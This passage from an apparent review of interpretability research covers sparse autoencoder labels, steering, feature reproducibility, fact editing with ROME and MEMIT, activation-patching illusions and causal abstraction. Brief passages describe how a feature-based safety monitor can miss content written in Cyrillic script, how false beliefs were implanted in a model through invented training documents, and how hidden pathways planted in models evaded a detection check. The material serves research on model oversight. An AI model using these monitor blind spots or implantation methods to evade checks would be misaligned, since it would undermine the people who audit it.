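Even an accurate label may not distinguish its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in Gemma 2 2B and the smallest Pythia model. The experts had used only 235 different labels. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features, and 82 per cent of features shared their label with at least one other.

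Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits. McCann calculates that a label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

Some of this repetition is harmless. The 101 features come from two models and many layers, and if a model passes the information that a noun is plural from one layer to the next, an SAE at each layer should have a feature for it. Repetition within a single layer is more troubling. Ten features at one place in one model were labelled "she", and nine at one place were labelled "promotes plural verb forms". Either these features do different things that the labels omit, or the SAE has split one concept across several features. The experts' notes suggest that labels do omit things. Some "plural nouns" features responded mainly in algebra, others in scientific writing or in several languages,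 and over half of the notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "sometimes".

Detection can't expose the problem, because it compares a feature's passages with random ones, not with those of a similar feature. McCann proposes finding the features most often active on the same texts as the one being tested. The judge would then see one passage that activates only the original feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and choose which fits the label better. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature, however well it did on detection. McCann has not yet run this test.

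A proposal that needs less computation divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. If 101 features shared a plural-noun label, a score of 0.95 would drop to less than 0.01. This seems too harsh, since it would penalise a correct label merely because other layers have similar features.

### Labels in another language

A feature's label names a concept, but it is based on a sample of passages, usually mostly in English. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether features still match their labels when the same content appears in a different form. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other letter by letter without changing the words.

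Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences and SAEs for Gemma 3 27B. Karne tested only features whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", and that were active at the end of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. If the labels are accurate, these features should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they were not.

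| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1 per cent of the Serbian sentences on average, about four times the rate for reworded English. The "Olympic athletes" feature responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

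Karne selected features that responded to English and Russian, which favours those languages, and acknowledges that the gap between them and Serbian is therefore an upper limit. The comparison between Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic alphabets doesn't have this problem. The language, wording and meaning are the same in both, yet at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text. Karne suspects this is because Cyrillic Serbian is rare in training data.

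An auditor who monitors a model with a feature labelled "violent content" would have no warning of such a gap, because the label doesn't indicate which languages it holds in. However, a miss doesn't prove that the model didn't represent the content, since a related feature may have been active instead.

Karne also found some of the better evidence that SAE features track meaning at all. For an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which differ in alphabet and wording, 39 per cent of the features active on either sentence were active on both. For unrelated sentences in the same two languages, the figure was 13 per cent. Features that only detected particular words would not produce this much overlap, so the labels in this study often describe something real but overstate how far it extends.

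### From labels to effects

People who steer with a feature usually assume that amplifying it will produce more of what its label names, and sometimes it does. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This supports the label in a way that no detection score could, because the output changed as one would expect from the label.

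High label scores don't guarantee such effects, as McCann notes from earlier work on single neurons. Munigety measured the effects for features with unusually clear labels in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026). The model, GPT-2 Small, had to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on the model's activations at the last word of such sentences and found features that responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to others.

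Without any intervention, the right name scored an average of 3.73 points higher than the wrong one. Removing a name feature reduced this gap by 0.7 points, and the effect matched the name the feature responded to. So the model uses these features roughly as their labels suggest. But when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98 per cent of prompts. The fifteen accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the rest could easily have contained the same information.

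How strongly a feature responded was also a poor guide to how much it affected the answer. Among the name features, the more selective ones tended to have less influence (r = −0.56), though this is tentative because there were so few features. When Munigety changed the wording of the prompts, the features still responded to their names but lost much of their effect, which a check of their activity alone would have missed.

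In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared label scores with steering results across 90 SAEs for three language models. They amplified features from each SAE while the model answered ordinary requests. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the labelled concept, how well it followed the request and how fluently it read.

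They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often, across all pairs of SAEs, the one with the better label score also steers better. The correlation was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was stronger among the SAEs with the fewest active features (0.54) and absent among those with the most.

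Many features barely affect the output, however well they are labelled. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for features that, when amplified, most changed how confident the model was about its next word. Steering with these features worked much better, and the correlation between SAEs' label scores and their steering performance disappeared. Picking the SAE with the best label scores is therefore a poor way to get good steering. Because the comparison is between whole SAEs, a well-labelled feature may still steer better than a badly labelled one from the same SAE.

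Weak steering with SAE features is partly due to their labels, not the features themselves. If a feature promotes units of measurement but its label mentions recipes, it will fail a test of steering towards recipes, and the failure will count against the SAE. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, found that simple methods steer better than SAE features, which considerably damaged the reputation of SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) repeats the comparison with labels chosen differently from those on Neuronpedia, the public website that supplies many of the labels in use. With the new labels, SAE features steered about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, which trains a small set of additional weights.

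Kim and colleagues built a system to tell these two kinds of failure apart. Three language models label each feature independently, and every label gets three different scores. The SAE is at fault if the passages that activate a feature have nothing in common or if two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line, while the labeling is at fault if the passages clearly share a pattern that the labels omit. A label with a high detection score and a low fuzzing score, like "cooking recipes" above, probably describes the general context but misses the specific words. Agreement between the three models is weak evidence because they may all miss the same things, so Kim and colleagues have experts look at the passages before they see the labels.

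### Training the SAE again

Earlier studies found that SAEs trained on the same model and data often learned substantially different features when only their random starting values differed. If training an SAE revealed the features of the model, training a second one should reveal the same features.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 25 million or more reconstructed activations of Gemma 2 2B almost as well as the reference.

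To compare the features themselves, they paired each one with a partner in the reference to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. In the table, a feature has a counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner. It has a strict match if the cosine similarity is also above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.

| Tokens | Counterpart, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK | Strict match, ReLU |
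|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

A feature's counterpart in another SAE can respond to something very different. In one pair with low similarity, the smaller SAE's feature responded to the word "average" and its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting. In a pair with high similarity, both features responded to comparatives such as "more than".

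The counterpart figures may also partly reflect the SAEs' starting values. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the features occupy the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). This would be very unlikely in dictionaries of this size unless both SAEs started from the same random directions. Features that had hardly moved would then match even if neither SAE had learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues observed that early in training, when reconstruction has nearly reached its final quality, most directions are still close to where they started.

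The low rates of strict matching also have a more favourable explanation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from many different starting values and separated the recurring features from the rest. The recurring features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. Together, however, these unstable features tended to occupy the same limited region of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise.

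An SAE's features can change while the region they span stays the same. Suppose one SAE has four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Another has (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Within each set, the features have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so both sets span the whole space. But every feature in the second set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every feature in the first, so none would count as a strict match. A claim about the whole region could still hold after retraining, even though labels for the individual directions would not.

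Recurrence across training runs helps researchers decide which features to label, and Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs by pooling features from several runs. Recurrence is weaker evidence about what the language model learned. An SAE trained twice on an untrained network would probably find many of the same single-word features both times, because the same words are in the input. Before treating a recurring feature as something the model learned, researchers would need to train SAEs on a version of the model with random weights too, and then intervene on the features that appear only in the trained model.

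## Edits and patches that work without finding the mechanism

Earlier sections used interventions as stronger evidence because labels and probes can describe information that a model never uses. But some interventions also mislead, because they change the output exactly as a researcher predicted while acting on a part of the network that normally contributes nothing to that output. The best-studied cases involve facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Researchers intervene on these with patches, which change an activation during a single run, or edits, which change the weights permanently.

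### From tracing a fact to editing it

Causal tracing is a version of activation patching in which researchers damage a prompt and look for activations that repair the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but put back the original activation at one token, for a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers to 0.5, say, the restored activations have repaired

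(0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 54 per cent

of the damage. This is their tracing effect. Repeating the procedure for every token and layer gives a map of where the model carries the information.

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. Averaging over many facts, they found large effects at the subject's last token, in the MLPs of early to middle layers. (An MLP is the small network within a layer that processes each token separately.) They took this as evidence that these MLPs store facts, and designed an editing method, ROME, to change facts there.

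ROME alters W, the matrix that turns an MLP's hidden activation into its output. Let k be the hidden activation at the end of "Eiffel Tower", and let m be an output that would make the model answer "Rome". ROME adds to W a matrix abᵀ, built from two vectors, so that

(W + abᵀ)k = m,

and chooses it to disturb the output for other activations as little as possible. The edited model then places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It is tempting to treat this as confirmation that the fact was in W.

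### Editing away from the trace

If facts were stored where tracing finds them, editing a fact should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is large. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, already produced correctly. They ran ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last.

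The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

This is partly a ceiling effect. When nearly every edit succeeds, little variation is left for tracing to predict, and the large share explained by the layer probably reflects failed edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, yet the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

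They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but not where a change to the weights can override it. Tracing did correctly point to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than on other tokens.

The traces can also change with a prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Some new editing methods still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) picks a block of neighbouring layers for each model this way, and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) edits the formula for a rule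 in early layers and instances of the rule in middle ones.

This can be reasonable, because an average over many facts may still point to a good range of layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects and editing success were strongly correlated across the layers of LLaDA (ρ = 0.98), but much less so in Dream (ρ = 0.33), where edits worked over a wider range of layers than tracing suggested. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact helps once one knows how well editing each layer works in general.

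### What edits leave behind

Most studies count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer to the old prompt. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested edited models on the same prompt with "not" added. If an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English, the model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it should not do so after "is not". They also made edits with the negated sentence and tested them on the plain one. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the target answer ("English") after edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers.

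| Set of facts | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The third column is hard to interpret by itself, since "not English" is true of a native French speaker and an unedited model might say it too. The last column is clearer. On three of the four sets, after edits with sentences like "her language is not English", the model usually answered that her language is English. Eight other methods gave broadly similar results. The edits seem mainly to tie the subject to the target word, regardless of how the sentence relates them.

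Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four sets, but the Wiki-CounterFact results don't fit that conclusion well. On that set, ordinary edits made Llama give the target after "is not" only 4 to 8 per cent of the time. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, so accumulated damage may explain some of the failures.

Edited models can also contradict their new answers. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4 per cent of prompts. When Liu and colleagues asked it whether the corresponding statements were true or false, its responses matched the edit only 37.3 per cent of the time.

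One explanation is that the old fact is still in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to recover such facts. They took 3,000 ROME edits, of the kind that would change what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton, and trained a single mask to make the model prefer the original answers again. The mask sets the same entries of the edited matrix to zero for every fact. In GPT-2 XL, it zeroed 10 per cent of the entries. On edits not used in training, the model preferred the original answer in 82 per cent of cases with the mask, compared with 0.2 per cent without it. Across three models and both editing methods, the figure with the mask ranged from 68 to 82 per cent.

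Since the mask was trained on other facts, most of what it restores must come from the rest of the network. The 1,700 test facts involved the same ten relations as the training facts and had only 204 different correct answers, so the mask may have learned to favour common answers to some extent. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers responds so strongly to it that the old answer no longer reaches the output. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, so the masked weights seem to matter for making an edit as well as for keeping it.

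Other training can change a model more deeply without locating the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat false claims as knowledge, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. After edits with AlphaEdit, a recent relative of ROME, the model mostly failed to apply the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and did not maintain them when challenged. Training on 40,000 invented documents that supported a claim, mixed with ordinary web text, worked much better. The model used the claim on questions several steps removed from it and often defended it in debate.

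This worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The comparison also disadvantages AlphaEdit somewhat, because AlphaEdit changes single facts and had to be applied to whole narratives one sentence at a time.

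### The subspace illusion

Hase and colleagues left open why edits work in layers that don't seem to hold the fact. Makelov and colleagues found a possible explanation while studying a finer kind of patch, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction v, of length 1. If h is the activation in the current run and h′ is the activation on the other input, the patched activation is

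h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

In the three-unit network from the first section, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. Suppose the current input is x = 1 and the other input is x = 5, so that h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Then v·h = 1/√2 and v·h′ = 5/√2, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0).

The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output the network gives for x = 5.

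| Direction of the patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone does nothing, although someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the input just as unit 3 does. Unit 1 is disconnected, meaning no change to it can affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but has the same value on every real input. The patch reads the difference between the two inputs from unit 1. Because v weights units 1 and 2 equally, the patch also writes half of that difference into unit 2, where the weight of 2 restores it to full size.

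The first section suggested setting units only to values they take on real inputs. That precaution doesn't help here, because the value along v, 5/√2, occurs when x = 5, even though the combination (3, 2, 1) never does.

Equal parts of the two units give the strongest effect. If v = (cos θ, sin θ, 0), the output is 1 + 8 cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. Training v within these directions to maximize the effect would therefore give (1, 1, 0)/√2.

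### Two directions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used the same kind of sentence as Munigety, in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a bottle to someone, and the model has to name that person. Earlier research had worked out much of how the model finds the answer, "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

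They trained one direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream, the list of numbers passed between layers, to which each component adds its output. They trained each one so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100 per cent closes the gap, and a larger one reverses it.

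| What the patch replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The part along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the direction's disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole activation slightly favours the right name. An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

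A random baseline supports the same conclusion. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in a randomly weighted MLP at the same place in the network, and patching along it had an even stronger effect. So whether such a direction works depends on where the MLP is, not on what it has learned.

The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect, and patching the MLP's whole activation hardly changed the model's answer.

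### From patches back to edits

A patch of this kind changes an MLP's output in almost the same way as a ROME edit does. The edit adds (b·h)a to the output, and the patch adds (v·h′ − v·h)Wv. Both add a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the activation along one direction. For a set of ROME edits, Makelov and colleagues calculated the closest equivalent that changes activations along a single direction. To do this, they had to let v have any length and replace v·h′ with 0. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edits and their equivalents were very similar. Without the disconnected part of v, the equivalents barely raised the probability of the new answer.

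An edit can work even if it targets a unit that played no part in the original answer. To make the three-unit network answer 5 when x = 1, an engineer can raise the output weight on unit 1 from 0 to 4, since 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. The edit works because the input can be read from unit 1.

This would explain why ROME works in so many layers. An edit that works through a dormant or disconnected part is fine for someone who only wants to change the model. But according to Makelov and colleagues, the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

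### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed distributed alignment search, the training method used in these experiments, reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that such directions simply reflect how networks represent information across many units.

They test unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuinely carrying the signal, by removing the disconnected part of its direction. That direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so by this test unit 3 would be an illusion too.

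That figure comes from using a vector much shorter than 1. If the vector is scaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also passes. This network has a single output, so whatever remains after removing the ignored part always points along (0, 2, 1), whatever the starting direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot define an illusion by itself. The case against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is stronger because it also rests on patching the whole layer and on the random weights.

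They also doubt the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream, and they regard the lower figure as a failure to find anything. They point out that halving the score gap means little if the model had almost no preference to begin with. But GPT-2 typically prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the score gap by 46.7 per cent lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this a substantial effect for one component when several carry the signal.

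The objection to the experiments on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model output a particular answer, such as "Rome".

### Which parts of a network are real

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got similar results, 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The dispute is less about the data than about how to describe the network. One can describe the three-unit network with a different set of axes: (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and unit 3. Adding up what each axis contributes to the output gives

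y = x − x + x.

Patching along the first axis replaces the first x with 5, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, two signals cancelled each other out and the patch changed only one of them, so nothing was dormant. Wu and colleagues accept both descriptions, because they think a network can have several correct abstractions and linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

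Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation. Patching the whole MLP suggests that it plays no part in the task, while patching along one direction suggests that it contains opposing signals, and they see no general rule for deciding which patch to trust. They still think it more likely that the MLP plays no part, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, although some attention heads do counteract others. They also expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part.

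They assume that attention heads and MLPs are real parts of the model, and that an explanation therefore shouldn't use axes that mix the two. They point out that these components tend to do different jobs, with heads handling information from the text and MLPs retrieving facts. They concede that without this assumption, it is much harder to call the MLP direction illusory.

Wu and colleagues assume less, which weakens what they can conclude from a patch. If any set of axes is allowed, a successful patch shows that some description of the network places the variable at the patched location, but not that the model depends on that location when nobody intervenes. If an engineer disabled the layer-8 MLP because of the patch, GPT-2 would probably still choose the right name.

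### States the network never reaches

One can avoid part of this dispute by asking whether a patch puts the network into a state it could reach on its own. The activation (3, 2, 1) fails this test. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that patches often produce states the network could not reach on its own. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The team found similar shifts in real models with three common methods. Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate. Christopher Potts, a co-author, had also signed the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

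Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted silent pathways in four language models without changing the models' answers on any test prompt. They then trained directions for patching in a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". When the pathways worked by pushing individual units outside their usual range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful patches got most of their effect from a planted pathway. Measuring the distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural ones did not detect these patches, whose activations tended to be closer to natural ones than those of other successful patches.

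The problem looked much rarer in models without planted pathways. At most 0.8 per cent of successful patches in GPT-2 and two Pythia models depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a grammar task, but only for directions that Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the one that carries the signal. These results give Wu and colleagues some support. However, all the patches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching because they expect fewer illusions, so the results provide little evidence about directions inside an MLP.

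The check also treats individual units as the parts that matter. It compares each unit with its own usual range, so it can miss a pathway in which every unit looks normal and only the combination is unusual. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways in the three larger models, the check's AUROC for detecting patches that relied on them was only 0.39 to 0.70. A version that also checks combinations of units reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these tests, but it scored 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen, no better than guessing.

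## Matching a network to an algorithm

Each patch in the previous section tested whether one part of a network carries one piece of information. A more ambitious approach starts from a complete algorithm that a person can follow and tests whether the network implements it.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always produce matching outputs.

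### Swapping one value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One possible algorithm computes a + b and then adds c. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have on a different input. If the algorithm runs on (2, 3, 4) but takes a + b from (7, 1, 5), that variable changes from 5 to 8 and the output becomes 8 + 4 = 12.

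The researchers then do the same to the network. They run it on (2, 3, 4) and replace the part they think holds a + b with its value from the run on (7, 1, 5), as in activation patching. If they are right, the network should output 12, which is the wrong answer for both inputs and different from what other hypotheses predict.

| Variable swapped | Value on (2, 3, 4) | Value on (7, 1, 5) | Predicted output |
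|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| b + c | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| a + c | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 9 | 13 | 13 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network's output equals the algorithm's.

High accuracy can still be uninformative. Replacing a layer's entire activation with the one from another input makes the network give that input's answer, so the hypothesis in the last row passes for any network that adds correctly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this hypothesis the trivial model because it is perfectly accurate but leaves the network a black box.

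### Learning a rotation

A network may not keep a + b in units of its own. Suppose one layer has two units,

h₁ = 0.6(a + b) − 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8(a + b) + 0.6c,

and the network outputs −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which works out as a + b + c. The activation is (−0.2, 6.4) for the input (2, 3, 4) and (0.8, 9.4) for (7, 1, 5). Swapping only the first unit gives an output of 8.8, and swapping only the second gives 13.2, so neither unit matches a + b.

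The direction v = (0.6, 0.8) does match it. The two activations measure 5 and 8 along v, so the patch adds 3v = (1.8, 2.4). The activation becomes (1.6, 8.8) and the output is −0.32 + 12.32 = 12, as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training a rotation of the activation space. It starts with an arbitrary rotation and assigns some of the rotated axes to each variable in the algorithm. It then does interchange interventions along those axes, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement. The network's weights stay fixed.

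Pîslar and colleagues used this method on a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (a, b and c) without errors. Up to layer 4, they could match the three numbers separately, so the network had apparently not added anything yet. By layer 11, they could match only the total. Between those layers, a + b matched better than b + c or a + c, probably because c comes last in the input and the network has no access to it while processing b. But no partial sum matched perfectly, and Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret an accuracy of, say, 70 per cent. The algorithm might be mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network.

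Their solution lets different algorithms apply to different inputs. In a second task, the network evaluated short logical formulas. One combination of two hypotheses covered 88 per cent of inputs with no failed swaps, while each hypothesis alone covered less than half. However, the researchers assigned inputs to each hypothesis after seeing which swaps succeeded, and there were only 64 possible inputs, so some of the improvement may come from this selection.

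### Why any algorithm can fit

Rotations are a small class of maps, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without such a restriction. If the map may be any reversible function of each layer's activation, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

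- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one place left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

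The two-unit network above fails the second condition. It has the same activation for (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 4), although b + c is 7 for the first and 6 for the second, so no map, however complex, can recover b + c from that activation. Larger networks seem to lose less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual design for language models, almost surely keeps all inputs distinct when its weights are random.

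A numerical example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a layer has a different activation for every input (a, b, c). The map relabels the activation for (2, 3, 4) as the pair (234, 234), and the activation for (7, 1, 5) as (715, 715). The first entry stands for a + b, which can be computed from it because the entry identifies the whole input, and the second entry preserves everything else.

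An interchange intervention now produces the pair (715, 234). No ordinary input has this label, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The algorithm (a + b) + c requires an output of 12, so the map translates the pair into an activation that makes the network output 12. To match a + (b + c) instead, the map uses an activation that leads to 8. This works for every possible swap without running out of activations, because there are only countably many swaps, while the activations that lead to a given output fill a continuous region.

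In this construction the map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to produce the answer the map selected. Hewitt and Liang's powerful probes had the same weakness, since they could learn a task from any activation that preserved the input. Explanatory faithfulness also has this problem, because the map determines which of the network's values count as matching the explanation's.

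### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones, and tested them on new pairs of inputs.

The first task presents two pairs of items, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A small three-layer network learned this almost perfectly. The natural algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which might suggest that the third layer no longer represented the separate comparisons. With non-linear maps, it matched all three layers almost perfectly. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80 per cent accuracy,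 compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Even the non-linear maps failed to match the network to one algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it matched those examples more than 99 per cent of the time, presumably by memorising them. The theorem's map may exist here too, but be too complicated to learn in this way.

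In the second task, a language model has to name Mary as the person John gives a bottle to. The algorithm checks whether the giver's name came first or second and outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, and only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four. The largest model began to improve at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

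These networks do not solve the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth condition. The maps can still succeed because every run in the test includes a swap. A map can use the swap to make the network give the right name, regardless of what the network would have answered without it.

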